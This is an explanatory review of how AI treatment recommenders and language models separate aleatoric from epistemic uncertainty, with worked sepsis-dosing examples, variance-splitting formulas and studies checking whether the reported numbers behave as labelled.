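# Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in AI Treatment Recommendations: What Each Tells Clinicians to Do

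## Two reasons a treatment recommendation can be uncertain

A treatment recommender is software that estimates how each available treatment would turn out for a given patient and proposes the one with the best estimate. Its estimates come from the records of earlier patients and can be uncertain in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty arises because patients who look the same in the records respond differently to the same treatment, so the next patient's outcome is uncertain even when the software estimates the average correctly. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the software has learned from too few patients of the relevant kind, so its estimate of the average may be wrong. A doctor who learns only that a recommendation is "uncertain" cannot tell which kind of uncertainty it has, and the sensible response may well depend on the kind.

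### Dosing a septic patient every four hours

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure triggered by an infection. The *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), the international guideline on the condition, estimates that there are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Vasopressors are drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

Doctors usually start with fluid through a drip and add a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, aiming for a mean arterial pressure of about 65 millimetres of mercury. For patients whose tissues are still short of blood after 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) accepts either a generous or a sparing approach to further fluid, based on low-certainty evidence. The October 2026 review *Sepsis* notes that two trials, CLOVERS and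 CLASSIC, found no significant difference in mortality between sparing use of fluid and the strategies they compared it with.

A well-known attempt to fill this gap is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere published in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning, a method that learns from recorded sequences of decisions and outcomes which decisions lead to the best long-run results. According to a later experiment with the system, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from 17,083 intensive-care patients whose stays the developers had divided into four-hour blocks. For each block, the software takes in vital signs, laboratory results, medical history and current doses, and matches the patient to one of 750 "states", which are clusters of similar readings. It then recommends whichever of 25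 dose combinations (five levels of fluid by five of vasopressor) has the best expected result for survival at 90 days. The doctor may follow or ignore the recommendation, and the system makes a new one from new readings four hours later.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) call the four-hour step a trade-off between the data available and the ability to follow sudden changes. They chose 90-day survival as the target because treatments that improve short-term readings, such as blood pressure, can worsen later survival. They had evaluated the system only on past records and describe it as "nowhere near ready" to direct doses.

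### Spread and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that remains among patients who look identical to the model, however many such patients it has seen. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, describes it as the uncertainty that someone with perfect knowledge of the outcome distribution would still face. Two patients who look identical to the model may differ in how well their hearts pump, and if the records lack that measurement, the effect of that difference looks like chance. Adding the measurement removes some of the spread, so aleatoric uncertainty depends on what the hospital measures as well as on the disease.

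Epistemic uncertainty is how far a model's estimate could be off because of limited data or imperfect learning. Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, give the examples of a new disease and a drug that doctors have seldom prescribed to a particular type of patient. A model that had the exact probability of each outcome would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if the patient were equally likely to live or die. Many textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but Young (2026) disputes that definition in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*.

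Even a large dataset can contain little evidence about particular treatment choices, as the sepsis records show. They cover about 246,000 dosing decisions, from 17,000 patients with about 14 four-hour steps each. Divided evenly among 750 states and 25 dose combinations, that is about 13 decisions per pairing, and doctors do not choose evenly. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the dose that the software recommends. In the other 237 states, the figure was 5% or less, which is at most about 16 decisions in an average-sized state, even though the developers had already excluded rarely used doses.

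A small calculation separates the two uncertainties. Suppose half of the patients who look like this one recover on the recommended dose. (An even split is not far-fetched in this setting: the 2026 paper *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* states that only about half of patients respond to fluid.) Count a recovery as 1 and anything else as 0. With a recovery rate *p*, the variance of one patient's outcome is

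*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25,

which is the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have. The number of patients in the records does not enter into it. It does enter into the standard error of the recovery rate, which is the typical distance between the rate in a sample of *n* patients and the true rate:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The standard error is 0.5/6, or about 8 percentage points, for 36 patients and 0.5/60, or about 0.8 points, for 3,600. Within two standard errors, the smaller sample is compatible with a true recovery rate between 33% and 67%, and the larger with one between 48% and 52%. If another dose has a firmly established recovery rate of 45%, only the larger sample is enough to prefer the recommended dose. An individual patient's estimated chance of recovery is 50% in both cases.

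Real data contain the same contrast. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* (Shayakhmetova, Tasbolatuly and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a blood test finds antibodies to at least one of 19 allergens. A positive test is not the same as having an allergy, and the model recommends no treatment. The study sorted 8,285 participants in a US health survey into nine groups by their blood levels of total IgE, the class of antibody involved in allergies, and eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. The estimated risk was 0.129 for the 2,409 people with low IgE and normal eosinophils, and 0.132 for the 36 people with low IgE and very high eosinophils.

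Both cells would show 13% on a screen, and their outcome variance is nearly the same, about 0.11. Their standard errors differ, at roughly 0.7 percentage points for the large cell and 5.6 for the small one, where one more positive test would have shifted the raw rate by almost 3 points. A third cell, with middling IgE and normal eosinophils, had a risk of 0.443 among 2,210 participants. The outcome there is close to a coin toss, yet the standard error is only about 1 point. Shayakhmetova and colleagues treat the spread in that cell as aleatoric, and add that no other predictor in their model would fully resolve it without antibody tests for specific allergens.

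The two uncertainties are linked because the standard error depends on the variance of the outcome. For a given number of patients, noisier outcomes make the model's estimate of the average less precise. With 100 patients, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points if the recovery rate is 95% and 5 points if it is 50%. At the 50% rate, it would take about 526 patients to bring the standard error down to 2.2 points. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in full-scale models, where individual predictions become less stable as the sample shrinks, as developers consider more candidate predictors, and as the signal weakens relative to the noise.

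Their worked example concerns death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built one model from 40,830 patients and used the same method to build another from a random 500 of them, 35 of whom had died. For one patient, the small model gave a risk of 0.24, with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. A clinician who saw only the 0.24 would not know that the interval ran from fairly low risk to very high.

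A patient from a small group with unpredictable outcomes will therefore tend to score high on both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty can be high while epistemic uncertainty is low only when there are many records of similar patients.

### Why one confidence score is not enough

The usual test of a stated probability is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of recovery will recover. Doctors need this agreement when they weigh benefits against harms. But calibration is a property of groups, so a model can be well calibrated without distinguishing between patients. In a unit where a fifth of patients die, a model that gives every patient a 20% risk of death is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help doctors tell who is at higher risk.

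A well-calibrated model can also have little data to go on for a particular patient. The 2026 paper *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* describes models built from 456 patients. Their calibration curves look quite stable, but the uncertainty around some individual risk estimates spans almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The allergy model is a milder case. Its calibration slope was 0.9998, where 1 is ideal, but Shayakhmetova and colleagues found a large error at the lowest predicted risks, about 0.10 predicted against 0.33 observed, and traced it to the cell of 36. The overall rate among those 36 people was near 0.13, so the 0.33 presumably comes from a handful of them whom the researchers held out in one round of testing. If so, it mostly reflects how much rates can vary in such a small group.

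Combining the two uncertainties into one score does not help either. The total variance of an outcome is the average outcome variance (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of the rate itself (the epistemic part). For a yes-or-no outcome the total depends only on the stated probability: at 50% it is always 0.25, whatever the mixture. Four quite different states of knowledge can stand behind the same 50%:

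| What the records support | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 similar patients, half of whom recovered | 0.2499 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| 36 similar patients, half of whom recovered | 0.243 | 0.007 | 0.25 |
| No similar patients, every recovery rate equally plausible | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| The dose saves all such patients or none, with no evidence which | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

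Across many such groups, all four could be well calibrated, because half of the patients would recover. But a doctor would learn almost nothing new from another thousand records in the top row, while one treated patient would be enough to settle the question in the bottom row. A confidence score calculated from the 50% is the same for all four.

Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, argues that a surgeon may care less about the score than about whether the doubt comes from thin data on certain patients, a flaw in the image or variation in the model. Some clinical tools already give an interval along with the score. The CRASH calculator for head injuries, which Riley and colleagues use as an illustration, puts one hypothetical 54-year-old's risk of death or severe disability at 59%, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The 59% shows how uncertain the patient's outcome is, while the interval shows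 the part of the model's uncertainty that comes from its limited sample.

### Two proposed reading rules

If a system can report the two uncertainties separately, someone has to decide what a doctor should do with them. Festor and colleagues proposed an answer in 2021, for a sepsis dosing system modelled on the AI Clinician:

- When aleatoric uncertainty is high and epistemic uncertainty is low, "experts should be particularly careful about the patient's evolution". The model has enough data to establish that patients in this state fare very differently from one another.
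- When epistemic uncertainty is high, "clinicians should not consider the model output as very valuable". The model has seen too little data, or has not learned well enough from it, to give an informed recommendation.

Both rules sound sensible and may be right, but they still need testing. They appear in the paper's introduction as an example of how separate numbers for the two kinds of uncertainty would be useful. The experiments tested a method for producing those numbers on toy problems and intensive-care records, and no clinician acted on either rule.

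The advice to watch the patient more closely makes sense only if watching can change what happens. A wide spread of outcomes at 90 days does not guarantee that early signs of trouble will appear in the next four hours, or that staff could do much about them. Closer watching also takes nurses and doctors away from other patients.

The advice to discount the recommendation assumes that the doctor has a better basis for the decision. Sometimes the doctor clearly does, for instance when the software has little data on a condition the doctor treats every week. But with a rare combination of illnesses, the doctor may have treated no more such patients than the software has in its data, and the guideline leaves much of the dosing decision to individual judgement anyway.

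## Producing the two numbers

Both reading rules need a system that reports two separate numbers after learning from only one set of records. Festor and colleagues adapted a method from game-playing software, described in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019). That software avoids actions with high aleatoric uncertainty because they are risky, and tries actions with high epistemic uncertainty more often because it can learn from them. A hospital cannot experiment with doses on patients, so the sepsis version shows the epistemic number to the doctor as a warning.

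### Learning the range of outcomes

Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the average return for each state and dose. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting slightly less. An average return of 50 could mean that every patient ends up near 50, or that half end at 0 and half at 100. The 2021 method therefore learns quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls. The median is the 50% quantile, and nine evenly spaced quantiles mark off the lowest 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of outcomes.

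A neural network takes in the state and the dose and outputs all the quantiles at once. Training penalises its errors unevenly. For the 90% quantile, an outcome above the predicted value is penalised nine times as heavily as one equally far below it, so training moves the prediction to the value that only a tenth of outcomes exceed. Most four-hour steps end with the patient still in intensive care, so there is no final outcome to learn from yet. The network learns instead from the reward at that step plus its own current estimate for the next state. Clements and colleagues point out that, as a result, the epistemic number reflects uncertainty about this one-step target rather than about the total return.

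The method also has to estimate how much the quantiles could have differed given the same records. Many settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, fit those records about equally well. Bayesian statistics gives each setting a probability based on how well it fits the records and how plausible it was beforehand. The spread of predictions across the probable settings shows how much uncertainty remains given the records.

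Nobody can calculate epistemic uncertainty exactly for a large neural network, so developers often approximate it with an ensemble. They train several models on the same task, each starting from different random parameters, and measure how much the models' predictions differ. Training brings the predictions together where records are plentiful, but where records are scarce, the models stay closer to their random starting points and their predictions differ more. Clements and colleagues use only two such networks.

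Ensembles are simple, but Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025) note in *MedBayes-Lite* that the resources needed to store, train and run one grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Monte Carlo dropout, a less demanding substitute, runs a single network many times with randomly chosen parts switched off and treats the variation in its outputs as disagreement. Hossain and colleagues built a dropout-based system for medical exam questions and found that ensembles were better at ranking its answers by risk of error. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues (2025) also consider ensembles more effective for structured health records, the kind of data the sepsis systems use.

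### Dividing the variance

Write *y*ᵢ(θ) for the *i*-th quantile that a network with parameters θ predicts for a given state and dose. Festor and colleagues use these definitions:

epistemic variance = mean over *i* of [variance over θ of *y*ᵢ(θ)]

aleatoric variance = variance over *i* of [mean over θ of *y*ᵢ(θ)]

The software calculates epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much the models disagree about each quantile and averaging the results. It calculates aleatoric uncertainty by averaging the models' predictions for each quantile into one consensus distribution and measuring its spread. Clements and colleagues prove that the two add up to the total variance of the predictions.

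Suppose an ensemble has two models, each predicting two quantiles of a score where higher is better. Model A predicts 60 and 80, and model B predicts 40 and 100.

| | Lower quantile | Upper quantile | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 80 | 70 | 100 |
| Model B | 40 | 100 | 70 | 900 |
| Average of A and B | 50 | 90 | 70 | 400 |
| Variance between A and B | 100 | 100 | 0 | |

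At each quantile the two predictions have a variance of 100, so the epistemic part is 100. The averaged quantiles, 50 and 90, have a variance of 400, which is the aleatoric part.

The more common way to split the variance performs the same operations in the opposite order:

epistemic variance = variance over θ of [mean over *i* of *y*ᵢ(θ)]

aleatoric variance = mean over θ of [variance over *i* of *y*ᵢ(θ)]

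*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, follows this pattern with both dropout and ensembles.

That 2022 paper is about learning agents in general, but the same arithmetic applies to doses. Models A and B both have a mean of 70, so the epistemic part is now 0. The aleatoric part is the average of 100 and 900, which is 500.

The total is 500 under either formula. The two models predict the same average outcome but different spreads. The common formula counts only differences in the average as epistemic, while the 2021 formula counts differences in any quantile. If model B had instead predicted 80 and 100, which are model A's predictions shifted up by 20 points, both formulas would have given 100 for aleatoric and 100 for epistemic uncertainty. For a given set of models, the 2021 formula never produces a smaller epistemic number than the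 common one.

A and B may also be only two draws from a much wider range of plausible models. For that case, Clements and colleagues estimate the epistemic part as half the average squared difference between the networks and the aleatoric part as the covariance of the networks' quantiles. Here that gives an epistemic part of 200 and an aleatoric part of 300. The epistemic number for the same four predictions can therefore be 0, 100 or 200.

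The problem also affects yes-or-no outcomes such as survival. The earlier table of four states of knowledge behind a 50% recovery rate used the common formula. The 2021 formula would swap the two parts in the row for a dose with no similar patients, making 0.167 epistemic and 0.083 aleatoric. If two models predict recovery rates of 49% and 51%, the epistemic variance is 0.0001 under the common formula and 0.005 under the 2021 formula, fifty times as much. A threshold for "high" epistemic uncertainty that works with one formula will not work with the other.

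Clements and colleagues averaged the models before measuring the spread because a poorly trained network can predict a wide spread that has nothing to do with randomness in the world. They tested this with a program that had to reach a goal past a cliff, where wind knocked it off the edge 5% of the time. A version that measured aleatoric uncertainty by a single network's spread overestimated it, took longer to find the safe path and fell more often during training.

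The common formula still looks more relevant for judging a recommendation, because the software recommends the dose with the best average outcome, and only disagreement about averages can change which dose that is. A doctor deciding how closely to watch the patient might care more that model B's lower quantile is 40 and model A's is 60. Either choice is defensible, but the doctor can't tell which one the developers made if the screen shows only the word "epistemic".

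### Two grids and an intensive-care database

Festor and colleagues first tested their method in simple simulated environments where they knew what the results should be. In one, a program earned a reward for getting from a starting square to a goal in a 7-by-7 grid where nothing was random. The researchers limited the data on the central square by giving each move from it only a 1% chance of entering the training data. The method correctly assigned that square high epistemic uncertainty, and aleatoric uncertainty was small everywhere.

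The other world was a 2-by-6 grid with a cliff between start and goal. Whenever the program walked along the edge, there was a 20% chance that wind would push it towards the drop. Aleatoric uncertainty was highest where the wind could affect the result most and fell near the goal, where less of the edge remained. Epistemic uncertainty was higher in the top right squares, which the program had seldom reached because it kept falling off. These results are encouraging, but they only test whether the numbers are higher in the right places, and the sizes could still be wrong.

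The researchers then used sepsis records from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database. They defined 752 states, including one for survival and one for death, and 25 doses, for a total of 18,800 state-dose combinations. Epistemic uncertainty fell as state visits rose. The most visited states mostly had low values, and high values appeared only in states with fewer visits.

According to the main text, these visits come from the patient records, but according to the plot's caption, they come from simulated runs of the learned policy. If the caption is right, the plot is weaker evidence that the number varies with the amount of patient data. The researchers also had no true values for real patients to check either number against.

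They also sketched a screen for clinicians. It would show a confidence score based on the epistemic number and indicate how variable the patient's outcome is, based on the aleatoric number.

### Counting patients instead of training networks

A later paper from the same group, *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (Valdettaro and Faisal, 2024), found a more serious problem. It tested an adapted version of the 2021 method on a small grid, with datasets of different sizes. The epistemic number always ended up low, even with 25 recorded moves in a world with 80 possible transitions. The number followed training progress regardless of the amount of data.

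A likely explanation is that the networks can train on a small dataset repeatedly until they agree, so their agreement does not indicate what the dataset lacks. This need not contradict the 2021 results, because states that come up often in training get more updates, and the networks may agree on them sooner. But the number would then only compare states within one training run, and a doctor could not use it to judge whether the hospital's records are sufficient.

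Valdettaro and Faisal propose a method for problems with a finite number of states, which works with counts and needs no neural network:

1. For each state and dose, count how many times patients moved to each possible next state.
2. Combine the counts with a prior, which is an assumption about the probabilities before any data come in. The result is a range of plausible transition probabilities that narrows as the counts grow.
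3. Draw many complete sets of probabilities from that range. Each set is one possible account of how patients respond to treatment.
4. For each set, calculate the average return and the variance of the return.
5. Take the variance of the averages as the epistemic part and the average of the variances as the aleatoric part.

The last step is the common formula. Step 4 needs no simulation, because the average returns solve a set of linear equations:

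**v** = (**I** − γ**T**)⁻¹**r**

Here **v** lists the average return from each state, **r** lists the rewards, **T** holds the probabilities of moving between states under the chosen treatment policy, **I** is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards, set to 0.999. A similar equation gives the variances. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of states, which is manageable for 752 states but not if patients were described in much finer detail. On the grid, epistemic uncertainty became small with more data and aleatoric uncertainty rose as the environment became more random, as they should.

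On the sepsis data, the results depended heavily on the prior. Valdettaro and Faisal began with one that treats all 752 states as possible next states. If *n* of the *N* patients on record for a state and dose moved to a particular next state, the estimated probability of that move is

(*n* + α)/(*N* + 752α),

where α sets the strength of the prior. The value that best fitted the data was 0.072, which makes the prior worth about 54 imaginary records for every state and dose. The researchers excluded doses with fewer than five records in a state. For a dose with exactly five, about 91% of the probability goes to moves that no patient on record made.

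As a result, the model treated transitions as essentially random. It could also rate a treatment with only a few recorded uses, all failures, above one with many uses and occasional success, because so few failures could not outweigh the imaginary records. Valdettaro and Faisal found this ranking in one state that stood out from the rest.

They then switched to a pessimistic prior that allows only the next states seen in the records, plus death. Under this prior, a dose with five records and no deaths still gets a 9% to 14% chance of death at the next step, depending on how many different states the five patients moved to. With hundreds of records, the risk added by the prior almost disappears. The prior in effect treats missing data as danger. That is a reasonable precaution in intensive care, but someone still has to choose it.

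The researchers used the pessimistic prior to search for a treatment policy that does well on average across the plausible sets of probabilities. By the model's own estimates, this policy raised survival by about 2.1% on average across states, and by 17.8% in the state with the largest gain, compared with a policy calculated with the original AI Clinician's method.

The sepsis analysis also suggests that the aleatoric number adds little when the outcome is survival. Valdettaro and Faisal gave a reward of 1 for recovery and 0 for death, and found that aleatoric uncertainty was closely tied to the estimated chance of survival. This follows from the variance formula for a yes-or-no outcome, under which a patient with a 5% chance of survival gets the same low aleatoric number as a patient with a 95% chance.

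### Confidence scores from language models

People also ask large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, about treatments. These models do not normally estimate a distribution of outcomes for each treatment, so the variance formulas do not apply directly. Researchers instead estimate uncertainty by asking the model to state its confidence, checking the probabilities it assigns to the words in its answer, or repeating the question and seeing how often the answers agree.

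A language model's confidence score estimates how likely its answer is to be correct, which in most studies means matching an exam key. A model could correctly report 95% confidence that guidelines recommend a certain drug even if half of the patients who receive it die. Clinicians can therefore learn very little from the score about how much patients' outcomes vary.

Stated confidence has become fairly well calibrated on exam questions, at least for the better models. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties. After each answer, the model rated its certainty from 0 to 100. The researchers then sorted the answers by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct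 answers.

| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 |

Gemini 2.5 came second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, because it was overconfident. The average error across models was 4.1 points for questions about skin but 14.1 points for social and preventive medicine. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

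Good calibration on ordinary questions did not carry over to questions whose correct option had been removed. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) used 500 questions from the same exam collection. On the unaltered questions, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time and stated an average confidence of 81%. The researchers then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose one of the remaining wrong options 81% of the time, yet its average confidence fell only to 69%. GPT-4o chose a wrong option less often, 62% of the time, but was much more likely than GPT-5 to do so with a confidence above 80%.

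The new option was not quite accurate, which may account for part of this failure. The question still contained enough information to determine the answer, but the answer was missing from the list. "None of these" would have been a fairer option.

The same researchers added warnings that clinical details might be missing. The strongest warning lowered GPT-5's average confidence by only about one percentage point. The warnings removed nothing from the questions, and GPT-5's accuracy stayed about the same, so keeping its confidence steady was arguably correct, although the researchers regard it as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

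Asking a model the same question several times takes more computing time but often gives a better signal of uncertainty. The usual measure is semantic entropy. A researcher collects several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. The result is 0 if ten answers all agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two treatments. Grouping by meaning is necessary because a model can give the same advice in different words. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that the text varied substantially between runs even at a setting meant to make the output less random.

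*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared several such methods on 1,810 clinical questions with ten openly available models. Semantic entropy, based on ten answers per question, performed best overall. Most methods that need only one answer were poor both at separating right answers from wrong ones and at calibration. Even with semantic entropy, the model that best separated right answers from wrong ones, Llama-3.2-3B (the smallest), was among the worst calibrated.

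Agreement is an imperfect measure because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on clinical problems where habitual reasoning leads to wrong answers. The models' repeated answers agreed far more often than their low accuracy justified.

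### Vague questions and missing knowledge

In work on language models, "aleatoric" often has a different meaning from the one in the sepsis papers. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for uncertainty from ambiguous inputs and conflicting labels, and "epistemic" for uncertainty from a model's lack of knowledge, though it acknowledges that the two are hard to separate completely. The question "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" is ambiguous without the person's age or medical history. A follow-up question might resolve that ambiguity, but more medical knowledge would not.

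In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this kind of ambiguity in isolation. They had GPT-4o make clear exam questions vague by leaving out clinical details, using less specific terms or adding mild contradictions. Because both versions of a question cover the same topic, a difference in their scores should mainly reflect the vagueness.

The measure of success was how often a method gives a vague question a higher score than a clear one, where 50% is chance. Semantic entropy scored between 45% and 62%, depending on the model and the question set. A model may well answer a vague question the same way every time because it assumes a typical patient without saying so, which would keep the entropy low. Asking the model directly did better in most cases, with results from 44% to 83%.

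Liu and colleagues' own method, a probe, reached 89% to nearly 100%. The probe is a simple classifier, trained on examples labelled clear or vague, that reads the model's internal activity just after it has processed the question and before it starts to answer. When the probe flagged a question as vague, the researchers replaced it with the original clear version, as if the user had supplied the missing details. This raised the share of correct answers by an average of 9.5 percentage points.

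Real users would probably gain less, since few would supply every missing detail. GPT-4o also produced all the vague questions from one set of instructions, so the probe may partly be detecting GPT-4o's style. The probe still worked on question sets it had not been trained on, but GPT-4o had rewritten those too. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the probe assesses only a question's wording, not whether its facts are true. It also doesn't measure missing knowledge, so a precise question about a disease the model has no information about could still get a low score.

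Hospital notes appear to be much harder than exam questions. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested whether models could recognise diagnostic uncertainty in patient notes from the MIMIC collection. The best off-the-shelf model was less than 6% accurate. Models given additional training for the task reached 59% to 66%.

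## Checking that the numbers mean what their labels say

A number labelled "epistemic" helps a doctor only if it rises when the model has little relevant training data, and developers often don't test whether it does. *Artificial intelligence uncertainty quantification in radiotherapy applications* (Wahid, Kaffey and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 56 studies and found that 77% did not state which kind of uncertainty they were measuring. Only a few tested whether the number could be used to detect unfamiliar cases, and 7% used more than one outside dataset. A hospital should therefore check the numbers itself, or ask an evaluator to, before anyone acts on the labels.

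### Does epistemic uncertainty rise for unfamiliar patients?

If the epistemic uncertainty number stays low for patients unlike any in the training data, doctors will trust recommendations with almost no evidence behind them. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues, 2025) showed that the usual accuracy figures do not reveal this failure. The study used the records of 7,664 men who developed prostate cancer during a US screening trial. From 34 items of information, such as tumour stage, first treatment and other illnesses, its models predicted whether a man would die of the cancer within 13 years of diagnosis, as 536 did.

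The researchers compared an ensemble of 500 neural networks, a Bayesian neural network (which learns a range of plausible values for each parameter) and a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). The ensemble and the Bayesian network make assumptions about parameters, which do little to control predictions far from the training data. SNGP makes an explicit assumption about the predictions themselves, that a patient's record is informative about similar patients but not about very different ones. Its layers roughly preserve the distances between patients, so its estimate of epistemic uncertainty grows with a patient's distance from the training data.

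All three methods had about an 86% chance of ranking a man who died of the cancer above one who did not, and all three had a calibration error of about one percentage point. Predictions should be worse for men with higher epistemic numbers. This was true of SNGP, but the ensemble and the Bayesian network made better predictions for those men.

To find out why, Blattmann and colleagues simulated data in which they varied the randomness of the outcome and the number of records independently. SNGP's epistemic number rose as records became scarcer. The other two numbers depended only weakly on scarcity but strongly on randomness, and were highest for predictions near 0 or 1. The researchers attribute this to training. When a predicted probability *p* is close to 0 or 1, large changes in the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), barely affect how well a model fits the records, so trained models can differ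 widely in their log odds. The researchers measured disagreement in log odds, but they argue that measuring it in probabilities would not remove the bias.

Ordinary statistics explains part of this pattern. Among 1,000 patients, the standard error of the log odds is 0.06 for an event rate of 50% and 0.23 for a rate of 2%, because rare events supply less information about their odds. The standard error of the rate itself falls from 1.6 percentage points to 0.4. A system can therefore rank the same two patients by uncertainty in opposite orders depending on whether it uses log odds or rates. The weak link with scarcity is more worrying. SNGP's insensitivity to randomness is not quite ideal either, since a true standard error depends on both the number of patients and the variability of their outcomes.

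The same group's *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* compared SNGP with ensembles for predicting deaths in hospital, and Blattmann and colleagues report that SNGP was again better at detecting unfamiliar patients. Outside that group, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested 17 methods using the inputs of 13 real datasets and outcomes they generated themselves, which let them calculate the correct uncertainties. A version of SNGP was one of the two best methods.

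They also found a serious gap in it. They trained models on white wines and checked whether the epistemic number was higher for red ones. SNGP gave a red wine a higher number than a white one 98% of the time. When they compared only red and white wines equally far from the training data, this fell to 55%, close to chance, and the best method, a plain ensemble, reached 67%. A classifier trained to tell the two apart reached 95%, so there was a difference to detect. The medical counterpart would be a patient whose readings are each unremarkable but have never occurred together in the training data.

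Results for photographs also vary with the test. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested how well 18 methods detect corrupted images, and DDU, which takes account of distance, came last. They had tuned the best method on that exact level of corruption, and it lost its lead when they changed the level. *Trust Issues* (2020) had already concluded that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect unfamiliar patients in medical tables. A hospital should therefore test with the kinds of unfamiliar patient it expects to see. For instance, it could have the developer leave one group out of training, then check whether the epistemic numbers are higher for that group.

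A rise in epistemic uncertainty can also be hard to interpret. In the sepsis system in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*, model uncertainty was higher for patients who died than for survivors, and it increased as death approached. The researchers attribute this to the small number of dying patients in the records and the many ways septic patients can deteriorate. That is plausible, but if dying patients' outcomes are also more variable, a measure that mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty could show the same pattern.

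A simpler check is to measure coverage, the share of patients whose set of possible answers includes the right one. Conformal prediction builds these sets to reach a stated coverage, often 90%. The guarantee holds only when new patients come from the same population as those the developers used to set the method up. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage for a group of kidney disease models fell from 97% to between 22% and 25% on patients from the MIMIC intensive-care database. Two of the models gave a single answer for almost every MIMIC patient, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

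Coverage is the share of cases in which a system's set of possible answers includes the correct one, and it can fall when the data come from a new source. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, one configuration covered 90.5% of eye images from the original collection and 65.7% from another. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (2026) found inadequate coverage when brain-wave recordings came from new patients, and raised it by up to 20% by giving more weight to similar cases. Coverage tests the system's total uncertainty, so it cannot show whether the aleatoric or the epistemic number is wrong. Measuring it also requires known outcomes, so a hospital has to use past patients.

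### Do the two numbers measure different things?

Most classification systems divide entropy, rather than variance, into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference between them. If the aleatoric and epistemic numbers always rise and fall together, the doctor learns no more from both than from either one alone.

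Mucsányi and colleagues applied this split to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every method, the rank correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means the two numbers put all the photographs in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Some correlation was unavoidable because ambiguous photographs were also scarcer in the training data, but the researchers estimated that this explained a correlation of at most 0.45. When they took the two numbers from two separate methods, the correlation fell to 0.15.

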